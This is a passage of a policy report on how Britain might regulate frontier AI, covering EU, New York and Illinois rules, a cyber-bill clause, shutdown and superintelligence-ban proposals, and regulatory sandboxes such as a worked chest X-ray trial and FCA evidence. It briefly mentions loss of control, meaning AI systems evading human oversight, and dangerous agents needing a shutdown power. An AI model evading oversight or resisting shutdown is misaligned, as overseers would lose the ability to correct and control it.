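Firms in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models, and the Commons committee acknowledges that these firms are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain can still regulate what anyone sells to British customers, as it does with cars and medicines, but whether a foreign company complies depends on what it would lose by refusing.

Ofcom has already struggled to enforce online safety law against a foreign website. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan, which had no offices in Britain, refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A large AI developer has more to lose, because defying a regulator would put its London staff, British business customers and government contracts at risk. The hardest developers to compel would be those with no British business,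 including some that publish open-weight models and earn nothing from most of their users.

### The EU AI Office

The EU has gone furthest in giving officials legal powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A non-EU company must also appoint a representative in the EU, which gives officials someone to serve with an order.

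The AI Office, which enforces these duties for the Commission, can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

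These powers would fill several of the gaps on the British list, but a provider may still put a model on the market without waiting for the AI Office to test or approve it. The act is also built around models that a company places on the market, so it gives regulators less power over a model that stays inside the company. The act's timetable had the enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, and a few months is too short to tell how readily the Commission will use them against an American company.

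### New York and Illinois

American states have chosen lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban, closer to California's SB 53.

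Unlike New York's law, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, which gives auditors time to learn a job that hardly anyone has done. But if progress continues at its recent pace, the first audited models will be several generations newer than the ones legislators had in mind.

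New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million. A $1 million fine would not deter a company of that size from launching a product, though the publicity might. Prosecutors and customers can also hold the company to its public framework. New York's revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it could also exempt a low-earning developer of a very capable open-weight model.

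These laws matter for Britain partly because they show which requirements developers have already accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will have to write incident reports for New York anyway, and Britain could ask for copies.

### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The closest Britain has come to a legal power over frontier developers is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers introduced the bill in November 2025 to update the 2018 rules on the security of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health. It extends those rules to data centres and to firms that run other organisations' computer systems. It also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure would disrupt an essential service.

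The bill's ordinary reporting rules show how an AI incident might be handled. A regulated firm would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive both. The duty would extend to significant incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. Data centres and digital firms would also have to warn affected customers.

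On 12 October 2026 the government announced that it would consider using the bill against AI risks. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the dangers. The Cabinet Office's announcement mentioned near misses and loss of control (AI systems evading human oversight). On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again.

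The most detailed description of the clause's reach comes from a critic, Smith (2026). In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, she writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. She says the powers would apply to companies anywhere in the world, but her account implies that they would reach a company only if an important British service regulated by the bill relied on its technology. For example, if an energy company or data centre used a model, or a product built on an open-weight one, the model and its developer could come within scope as a critical supplier.

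That route makes sense for a model that helps to run a power grid. It fits badly with testing before release, because no power company is using the model yet, though the developer might already count as a critical supplier through an earlier model. It would also be a poor way to deal with a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, since that danger doesn't depend on whether the developer sells to utilities.

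Ministers plan to consult industry and then set the detailed requirements in secondary legislation, so developers won't know exactly what they have to do until those regulations appear. Leaving the tests out of the act is sensible because the technology changes quickly, but it also means that Parliament is approving the power before it can see how ministers intend to use it.

Smith mainly objects to the timing. The government added the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Only a fortnight before that debate, the Cabinet Office had promised to work through the details with parliamentarians and technical experts. MPs had another opportunity on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments. But at that stage MPs deal with changes to a bill they have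 otherwise finished, whereas a committee would normally examine a new power over a whole industry line by line.

The amendment shows how quickly Parliament can move when a suitable bill is already passing through. The Online Safety Act took 34 months to draft and pass, but this clause went from tabling to consideration by both Houses in about five weeks. Ministers got that speed by giving up most of the scrutiny. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes to the bill on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before Royal Assent, and the AI powers will then need regulations before they have much practical effect.

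### A shutdown power and a ban on superintelligence

Some parliamentarians wanted the bill to go further. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. Peers were also calling for such powers in September 2026, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

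A shutdown power would be useful if a dangerous agent were running on British machines, but not if it were running in Virginia. Switching off a whole data centre could also cut off the hospitals and banks that share it. A power to stop a single system would therefore probably be more valuable than a power to shut down the whole centre, provided that officials could identify the system in time. They would need to rehearse the shutdown with data centre operators before an emergency.

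Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has also proposed a ban. His Artificial Superintelligence Bill, introduced on 8 September, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far exceed human abilities. More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter, published by ControlAI, asking Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short speech to make the case for a new law. Bills introduced this way very rarely pass without government support. The second reading was set for 13 November.

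Narayan also argued that Britain had already banned superintelligence in effect, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Lawyers whom Breese consulted did not accept this, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from committing a crime. Copyright law also does little to restrict models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, it dropped that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

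A ban would be clearer than a copyright claim, but it would face the first gap on the committee's list. A court would need a test for superintelligence, and a test based on results might identify a system only after it was built. A workable ban would have to prohibit something earlier and easier to measure, such as training above a certain scale or letting AI systems design their successors without supervision. No company is known to be building a superintelligent system in Britain, so a ban on developing one would have little immediate effect. Its supporters' better argument is that a country asking others to sign a treaty in 2027 would be more convincing if it had already accepted the rule itself.

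### Whether a law would cost Britain access

Reynolds's fear of losing access to the newest models applies to far milder laws than a ban. Constantin reports that Reynolds also said no single country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

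The Guardian, which Constantin cites, reports that officials fear a new regulator would endanger AISI's ability to test models before release, although AISI had already lost that access for 17 days without any law creating such a regulator.

The other is the ability of British businesses and the public to use new models at all. Smith argues that this matters for security as well as growth, because Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and needs the best models to find flaws in its software before attackers do. She cites *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The study compared releases with those in the United States and found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

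Smith attributes the British delays to "regulatory friction", but the figures, which record only how often a release came late or never came, do not show whether the cause was a law, a shortage of computing power, a staged launch or a commercial decision. Britain had no statute on frontier models, so a frontier AI law cannot have caused its 7%. Data protection, online safety or competition law might have caused some of it. The EU's rules might have too, because companies often treat Europe as one region and hold a product back from Britain along with its neighbours. OpenAI's video generator Sora launched in the United States in December 2024 but did not reach Britain or the EU until the end of February 2025, months before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began.

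The gap between the two percentages is more informative, but it is only four releases in every hundred. The AI Act may not explain all of it, because the EU also has its own competition rules for large platforms and enforces privacy law more strictly. A raw percentage also gives a week's delay to a minor model the same weight as the permanent loss of a major one. For a hospital's cyber defences, losing the best model could matter more than waiting a month for ten others. The study covers public releases, so it is not evidence either way about AISI's early access.

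Individual cases support both sides. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which can handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It still planned to offer the model in Britain, whose data protection law was almost identical. Meta seems to have been worried less by the law's wording than by uncertainty about how European regulators would apply it. This suggests that a British statute with clear tests and deadlines would be less likely than a vague one to drive developers away.

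Apple's case counts more strongly against Byrne's position. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage rather than comply with a secret government order to provide access to encrypted data. The American government took Apple's side, and that August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

The Competition and Markets Authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in April 2023, although both companies were American. Microsoft stayed in the British market and restructured the deal to meet the authority's concerns, and the authority cleared the new version that October. But American competition officials were also trying to stop the deal, so Microsoft could not count on its own government for protection.

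Britain's small share of the world economy supports Reynolds's position. It produces around 3% of global output, compared with roughly a sixth for the EU, so a developer would lose much less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. But the decision to leave would also depend on how much work compliance took. A British law that accepted the safety documents, incident reports and audits that developers must already produce for the EU, New York and Illinois would add little work, and few companies would give up British customers to avoid submitting the same documents again.

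A power to test models before release or halt their launch poses a greater risk to access, because the EU does not make developers wait for a test and the US government has shown that it wants to go first. Reynolds treats these powers and the reporting duties as a single choice, but Parliament could enact the reporting duties now, at little risk to access, and make the power to halt a launch depend on an agreement with the United States.

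## How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which chosen firms test a product, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. It can help when the law blocks a useful AI product. For example, a hospital cannot give a job to software, however good, if the law reserves that job for a person. A sandbox lets the government try out a change in the law on a limited number of people before deciding whether to apply it to everyone.

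Sandboxes mostly cover products built on AI models. They do little about the dangers of a new frontier model, such as its ability to hack, because a developer in Britain needs no waiver to release such a model.

### One product from application to exit

Suppose a British company has adapted a general-purpose model to read chest X-rays and named the product Firstlight. When Firstlight finds nothing wrong, it sends a report straight to the patient's doctor, and no radiologist looks at the scan. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) explains that this would be illegal because the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations make identifiable, registered health professionals responsible for each scan, including its interpretation. Software can draft a report or flag a problem, but it cannot take this responsibility because it cannot be registered as a health professional.

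The company applies to a sandbox for medical imaging. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) pioneered regulatory sandboxes in 2016, and its entry tests would suit Firstlight well. The FCA asks whether a product falls within its field, is genuinely new, benefits consumers, needs a sandbox and is ready for testing. Firstlight needs a sandbox because a law prohibits it. A version that only drafted reports for a radiologist would fail that test, since hospitals can already use one. To show it is ready, the company supplies results on old scans, broken down by patients' age, sex and ethnicity, and proof that it can pay compensation.

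The regulator and the company then agree which rule to relax. At three named hospitals, Firstlight may report a chest X-ray as normal without a registered professional. A professional still decides whether the patient needs the X-ray, and a radiologist still reports every scan that Firstlight does not call normal. The law on medical devices and data protection applies in full.

In the first stage of the trial, a radiologist checks each of the first 3,000 "normal" reports before it goes out, so patients face little extra risk. If the true rate of missed serious problems is m, the chance of finding none in n reports is (1 − m)^n, which falls below 5% once m exceeds about 3/n. If the radiologist finds no misses in the 3,000 reports, the regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Firstlight may then send up to 20,000 normal reports by itself over the next 12 months,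 while a radiologist re-reads a random 10% of them.

Re-reading one report in ten catches only about one mistake in ten. At a miss rate of 0.1%, about 20 of the 20,000 patients would get a wrong report, and the radiologist would find about two of them. If the regulator's rule is to pause the trial when the radiologist finds a sixth miss, a trial with a 0.1% miss rate has less than a 2% chance of being paused. But if an update to the underlying model raised the rate to 0.5%, the radiologist would take about seven months, on average, to find the sixth miss, and by then around 60 patients would have had wrong reports.

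The regulator therefore needs other warning signs, such as patients who return with symptoms, and should require full checks again after every update. Responsible AI UK (2026), a network of researchers, also suggests tracking bias, user feedback and how often people overrule the system. It recommends intensive monitoring while a regulator is unfamiliar with a technology and lighter monitoring later.

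Liability needs settling before the first scan. A patient whose cancer Firstlight missed could still sue, because DSIT's proposal would not affect claims under consumer law, contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs). But a waiver may weaken the claim, because breaking a safety regulation can be useful evidence of negligence, and a hospital with a waiver has not broken one. The patient would also have to find out what happened. The company's licence could deal with both problems by requiring hospitals to tell patients that no person read the scan, and by making the company pay compensation without proof of fault.

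When the 12 months end, the waiver expires and radiologists go back to reading every scan, unless the regulator grants an extension. DSIT calls this a "cliff-edge", because a product that has worked well for a year becomes illegal overnight. The regulator has to decide before then whether to end the trial, extend it or recommend changing the law for every hospital.

It also has to publish what it learned, including any failures. If preparing the rules, choosing the firms, running both stages and changing the law took two years in all, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would grow at least eightfold in that time at the pace AISI measured. A new law that approved only the tested version of Firstlight would already be out of date when it took effect. Setting a maximum miss rate and a method of checking it would let the law cover later systems, including those of competitors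 that never joined the sandbox.

### Advice, assurances, waivers and test environments

Responsible AI UK, drawing on work by the OECD, lists three ways regulation can hold a product back. Compliance may cost too much, the rules may be unclear, or the law may prohibit the product. Governments use the word "sandbox" for several kinds of scheme, and each suits a different obstacle.

An advisory sandbox helps when the rules are unclear. Officials explain how the existing law applies, and the firm still has to obey all of it. DSIT says that most British sandboxes work this way. One is the AI Airlock, run by the medicines regulator, the MHRA. It has worked with TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and writes clinical notes. Software that only takes dictation faces lighter rules than software that influences treatment, so the developer needs to know what separates the two. It also needs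 to know how often it can update the model without repeating the approval process. In November 2026 the MHRA announced another Airlock, for digital mental health products, in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

Advice can be enough because firms often think the law is stricter than it is. Responsible AI UK gives the example of truly anonymised data, which British data protection law does not cover but many organisations treat as if it were covered. It wants the government to offer hotlines and advice centres before suspending any safeguards.

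With a no-action assurance, the regulator promises not to punish a firm for a possible breach during the trial. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, a lender that used machine learning to assess borrowers. An assurance leaves the rule in force, so a customer can still sue over a breach and another regulator can still act. It suits a firm that is probably within the law but cannot be sure.

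A waiver changes or removes the rule for the length of the trial. Firstlight needs one because advice would not make its reports legal. A regulator can usually waive rules it wrote itself, but only a legislature, or someone it has empowered, can set aside an act.

A technical test environment supplies data, software or computing power but does not change the law. The FCA's Digital Sandbox, for example, offers artificial financial data, so a start-up can test a fraud detector without handling real customers' records. This lowers development costs but cannot show how real people will respond to the product.

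The FCA's 2016 scheme combined several of these tools: guidance, no-action letters, limited authorisation for new firms and waivers of the FCA's own rules. It could not waive an act of Parliament. DSIT nevertheless cites the FCA's record as evidence for the more powerful sandboxes that ministers now want, which make "statutory modifications", though it provides little evidence about how those would work.

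| Scheme | What a firm can get | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2016 | Advice, no-action letters, waivers of FCA rules | Set for each test |
| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Guidance and protection from fines | Set in an agreed plan |
| Utah, 2024 | Lower fines, time to correct a breach, relaxed rules | 12 months, renewable once |
| Texas, 2026 | Waiver of state rules | 36 months, extendable |
| US SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waiver of federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten in total |
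| UK cross-economy powers (planned) | Changes to acts and regulations | Not yet set |

### European and American schemes

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. The original deadline was August 2026. A developer agrees on a plan with the national authority and tests its system under supervision before putting it on the market. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the developer can use to help show that its product complies with the act.

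The EU scheme mainly offers advice and a no-action assurance. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act for what happens in the sandbox, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. Authorities can suspend a test if they find a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce. A separate article relaxes one rule by letting developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves an important public interest and strict conditions apply. Firstlight might use that provision to train on old scans. Article 57 would not override a national law requiring a doctor to sign the report.

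American states have gone further. Utah's AI office negotiates a separate agreement with each firm. The agreement can reduce fines, give the firm time to correct a breach or relax a state rule. In one agreement, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone, much like the first stage of the Firstlight trial.

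The Texas scheme began in January 2026 under a broader AI law. During a test, state officials cannot punish a participant for breaking a rule the state has waived. Participants must report quarterly on the system's performance, its risks and users' feedback. The state cannot waive the law's core bans, including those on AI built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Neither state can suspend federal law, so a medical product may still need federal approval.

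The SANDBOX Act, which the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would fill that gap. A company would ask the White House science office for relief from federal regulations and explain how it would limit risks to health, safety and consumers' finances. The agency responsible for each rule would have 90 days to decide, with a possible extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the science office would presume that the agency had no objection. The office could also overturn a refusal. These terms heavily favour the applicant, especially when the agency is short of staff, and the relief could last ten years, far longer than most experiments need.

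### The AI Growth Lab

The British plan began as a scheme for AI alone. In October 2025 DSIT asked for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, a single sandbox for products in any sector. DSIT's main argument was that many rules were written for work done by people or for products that stay the same after approval, and AI often fits neither case.

DSIT proposed three layers of law. An act of Parliament would let ministers create sandboxes and would list the rules that no sandbox could modify. Secondary legislation would then set up each sandbox, for example one for AI in planning decisions, and specify which regulations it modified and for how long. Each firm would receive a licence with its own safeguards, monitoring and restrictions. For Firstlight, the secondary legislation would relax the rule on who may report a scan, and the licence would name the three hospitals and limit the number of reports.

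This design puts the details that change most often in the licence, which is the easiest document to change. If the 10% re-reading rate proved too low, officials could raise it without going back to Parliament. They could also end a pilot at any time.

DSIT offered two ways of running the Lab. Central government could operate it with a committee of regulators and use AISI's knowledge of what AI can do. This would give firms a single point of entry and suit products that cross several sectors. Alternatively, a lead regulator could run each sandbox, which would put the people who know the sector in charge. Firstlight could involve the medicines regulator, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, and the Information Commissioner's Office, so somebody would have to settle disagreements between them. Responsible AI UK warns that getting several regulators to agree on entry tests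 and monitoring can delay the start. Some of its researchers would prefer an independent body, to keep politics out of the decisions.

The Lab would be open to start-ups, large companies, public bodies and global AI developers. Besides radiology, DSIT suggested delivery robots, which face pavement and road laws dating as far back as 1835, and environmental assessments for planning applications. It also wanted ministers to be able to make successful changes permanent by secondary legislation, so that firms outside the trial would also benefit.

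### The Regulating for Growth Bill

By May 2026 ministers had widened the plan to the whole economy. In *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), the UK government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that would allow existing laws to be "modified or suspended" for trials in live markets. The examples now included new medicines, crewless ships and defence technology as well as AI. If a trial succeeded, ministers could use the bill's powers to write the change into law quickly. The powers would apply across the United Kingdom.

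The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses published in July, sets out the intended steps. Officials first identify a law that blocks innovation, and the government legislates for a sandbox. Only then can firms apply, agree the safeguards and start testing. After the trial, officials evaluate the evidence and ministers decide whether to seek a permanent change. A firm with a new kind of product could therefore have to wait for ministers to create a suitable sandbox before it could apply.

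According to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), the bill would also speed up recognition of approvals from trusted foreign regulators, which could spare some products a British trial. It would strengthen regulators' duty to support economic growth and let ministers tell them what growth means in their sector. The government says safety and other core duties would still come first. Even so, a regulator that supervised Firstlight would be under pressure to help the product succeed while deciding when to stop it.

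Ministers do not appear to have introduced the bill by early December 2026, and they have published no text. In the latest official timetable, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), HM Treasury promised in September that the powers would be "ready to deploy next year". If so, the first usable power will come at least 14 months after the call for evidence, and each sandbox will then need its own secondary legislation.

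### Which protections ministers could not waive

Without a bill, no protection is legally guaranteed yet. The government's published lists of protections also differ. In its call for evidence, DSIT said it intended to protect consumer law, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property, but it left out safety when it asked the public about the list a few pages later. In the King's Speech notes, the government promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights but didn't mention intellectual property. In the July guide, it promised to maintain "standards and protections" but named none. The shorter lists may be summaries, but only the text of the bill can settle which protections will apply.

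Safety is the hardest item to define. The radiation regulations exist to protect patients, so a ban on modifying any safety provision would seem to rule out DSIT's own radiology example. Ministers could instead protect a level of safety rather than every safety rule. A trial could then replace a radiologist's signature with another check if patients were at least as safe. That would be more flexible than a list of laws that trials can't modify, but officials would have to judge whether the replacement was good enough, often before they had much evidence.

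Responsible AI UK accepts that rules requiring a human to do a job are good candidates for a trial when AI matches human performance, but it would keep safety standards intact where harm could be irreversible. Both principles apply to Firstlight, since a cancer missed for a year may become untreatable. One answer would be to allow the trial only where the present system also causes serious harm through delay, and to compare the two.

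The network also wants to protect equality law, environmental standards, the main principles of data protection, and the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The consumer association Which? also asks ministers, in *DSIT consultation on proposed AI Growth Lab*, to add privacy, data protection and protection against discrimination. Discrimination matters in a trial like Firstlight's because a low average miss rate could hide a much higher one among a small group of patients.

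### Support, worries and the government's replies

Radiology is also the government's best argument for the powers, because refusing to test Firstlight would carry a risk too. Over the past year, British hospitals failed to report nearly 750,000 patients' scans within four weeks, 31% more than the year before. The government expects demand for imaging to grow by about 7% a year and the number of radiologists by only 3.9%. If both rates lasted five years, each radiologist would have about 16% more scans to handle. The government also says that each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%.

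These figures are a good reason to test automation, but they do not show that it works. The government also reports that AI beats between 78% and 90% of radiologists on certain prediction tasks, but these tasks are only part of a radiologist's job. A supervised trial could show whether AI keeps this advantage in a busy hospital with old equipment and incomplete records.

Several groups outside government support a general power. Carr calls it "overdue", ten years after the FCA's scheme began. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) propose a UK Innovation Office, established by law, to oversee trials in every sector and ensure that successful ones lead to reform. They argue that many regulators struggle with disruptive businesses. The Professional Standards Authority's *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology AI Growth Lab* (2026) welcomes a shared approach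 in health and social care, where responsibility is fragmented, because it could reveal problems that a single regulator would miss.

Which? also prefers a cross-economy scheme to separate ones, but it worries that someone harmed by a product that crosses several sectors may not know where to complain. Regulators also define vulnerable consumers differently. Which? wants the Lab to look for places where consumers need new protections, as well as for rules to relax. DSIT's plan concentrates on rules that hinder firms, but a trial of Firstlight might well show that patients need a right to ask for a human reading.

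Responsible AI UK fears "risk washing", in which a firm presents its place in a sandbox as a sign of safety to impress customers and investors. A strict rule on advertising would help, as would publishing every trial's results. The network also objects that DSIT gave the people affected by the products no part in designing or judging the trials, and it proposes public panels and user-led audits. For Firstlight, patients might care about things a miss rate doesn't measure, such as whether they can speak to anyone about a worrying scan.

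The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* argues that the Lab, if it worked well, would make AI easier to adopt, but that skills shortages and poorly prepared data are more important barriers. For example, a regulatory waiver would not help a hospital whose scans are stored in incompatible systems.

The government replies that the bill "is not about deregulation" and promises strict controls, time limits, oversight by regulators and the power to stop a trial. DSIT has also promised to preserve claims for compensation, which partly answers the criticism from Which?, but ministers have not replied in detail on other points. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether DSIT would publish a response to the call for evidence, Narayan said only that the submissions would inform policy and that further details would follow shortly, according to Hansard.

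The sharpest disagreement is over what should follow a successful trial. BILETA (2026), an association of technology law scholars, wants to turn the evidence into streamlined secondary legislation, while the network Responsible AI UK fears that a fast route would weaken democratic checks. It would accept such a route more readily for detailed sector regulations than for acts, and preferably after several trials. Firstlight's three hospitals might all have newer scanners than average, or staff who were unusually keen on the technology, so a second trial elsewhere would be worth the delay.

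In October 2026 HM Treasury announced early work on a sandbox closer to frontier AI, for cyber security agents that would defend critical infrastructure, public bodies and industry. Such an agent might have to act within seconds, before anyone could approve its decision, and a mistake could shut down a hospital or a power station. Checking one action in ten afterwards, as in the Firstlight trial, would be too slow. The agent would first need to pass tests on a copy of the network, and operators would need a tested way to switch it off.

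## What regulatory sandboxes have achieved

The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run its scheme since 2016, and economists can track the firms through investment records and company accounts. By the end of 2023 it had received 629 applications and accepted 172, according to the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). AI sandboxes are newer and far smaller, and so far they have produced more reports than measured outcomes.

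### Investment in the FCA's sandbox firms

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the firms that the FCA admitted in five groups between 2016 and 2019. The FCA looked for real innovations that were ready to test, and investors look for much the same thing, so the admitted firms might have raised more money even without the sandbox. This selection bias would make a direct comparison with ordinary start-ups misleading.

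The economists tried to account for this selection in two ways. They compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, since both groups passed the same selection process. They also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and other respects.

Both comparisons produced nearly the same result. Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital than the others, which the economists estimate is an extra $700,000 or so for an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. If each quarter were independent, a firm's chance of raising money at least once in two years would rise from about 40% to about 54%.

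The 15% figure is less reliable. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage can depend on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. They got similar results with methods designed for data full of zeros, so the effect is probably real, but the change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret.

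Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much, but not all, of the selection bias. Before entry, the two groups raised money at similar rates, which suggests that the FCA did not simply take the most promising firms first. But firms also choose when to apply, and the FCA admits only those that are ready to test a product. Such firms are probably about to look for launch money anyway.

Investment rose in the first quarter after entry, while the six-month tests were still running, so investors were at first reacting to admission itself. The effect had faded after about two years. Small and young firms, about which investors know least, gained the most. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed the FCA's advice less. The economists conclude that admission worked as a certificate of quality and that the advice reduced legal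 uncertainty. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that entrants were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found a less favourable result. They matched each sandbox firm with a similar high-growth start-up, using 46 pairs to compare company accounts and 38 to compare fundraising. The sandbox firms did better than their matches, but they did no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the FCA picked good companies but did not noticeably speed their growth. However, a study with 38 pairs can easily miss a moderate effect, so a temporary gain in funding remains likely, though its size is uncertain.

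More encouragingly, after one start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared outside the scheme in the same industry, and they raised more money. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that competitors can copy a regulatory solution. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms knew they could propose the same. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow. If the effect is real, it is the best argument for the scheme, because a sandbox that helps only its own participants reaches very few firms.

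Evidence from other countries is weaker. Goo and Heo (2020) compared nine countries and found that investment in financial technology rose after governments introduced sandboxes. But a government may well open a sandbox because its financial technology industry is already growing quickly, which would produce the same pattern. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) cites a World Bank review in which policymakers gave mixed accounts of whether sandboxes had increased competition.

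### What investment figures leave out

Investors want a return, and a product can earn one at its customers' expense. For example, a lender might enter a sandbox with software that finds borrowers who will accept high interest rates, and investors might like it very much. If the regulator noticed the problem and the lender dropped the product, the sandbox would have protected the public, but an economist who judged it by funding would record a failure. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet measure the effects on consumers or financial stability.

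The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) reviewed the sandbox's first year. Three-quarters of the 24 firms in the first group completed their tests. Of those, about 90% were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40%, or only about seven firms, had received investment. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how many would have launched or found investors without the sandbox.

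The review mostly describes precautions taken to protect consumers. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the funds went missing. Qualified advisers checked automated financial advice before customers acted on it. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value, and it had to hold extra capital in case it could not. The FCA reports that every test followed its standard safeguards, but this does not show that customers ended up better off. In one trial that came closer to showing this, a large firm tested a savings tool against a control group of comparable customers, and those with the tool saved at a significantly higher rate. Sandboxes would produce much better evidence if regulators required such comparisons wherever practical.

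The FCA did learn about obstacles that would have been hard to discover without the trials. Banks were refusing accounts to whole categories of start-up, especially those using the technology behind digital currencies. Relaxing an FCA rule would not have solved this, because the decision belonged to the banks. Some firms that wanted to sell insurance could not meet the entry requirements for insurers even for a small trial, so they had to work as intermediaries for an established company. Nine of the 50 firms accepted in the first two groups never managed to test at all, for reasons that included failing to find a partner.

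Demand has since outgrown the sandbox. Applications rose from 52 in the year to March 2025 to 142 in the following year, while acceptances went from 16 to 14, although the FCA was still considering some of the later applications. Each firm gets its own case officer, so the sandbox cannot grow without more staff. Ahern describes sandboxes as helping "the chosen few, not the many" because a hotline or published guidance can reach hundreds of firms for the same effort.

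### Results of the AI schemes

AI sandboxes have attracted many applicants but tested few products. The table lists the schemes with the clearest records. The numbers for the Information Commissioner's Office and Norway cover only the first round.

| Scheme | Applied | Chosen | Period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Airlock, pilot | 40 | 5, of which 4 finished | Spring 2024 to March 2025 | Recommendations |
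| UK AI Airlock, phase 2 | 51 | 7 | Six months of work with firms, in a one-year programme | Recommendations, and evidence to a national commission |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 64 | 10 | About a year from 2019 | Exit reports and a code of practice for universities |
| Norway | 25 | 4 | Three to six months per project | Published reports on each project |
| Spain | 44 | 12 | Testing from April 2025 | 16 guides to the EU AI Act |
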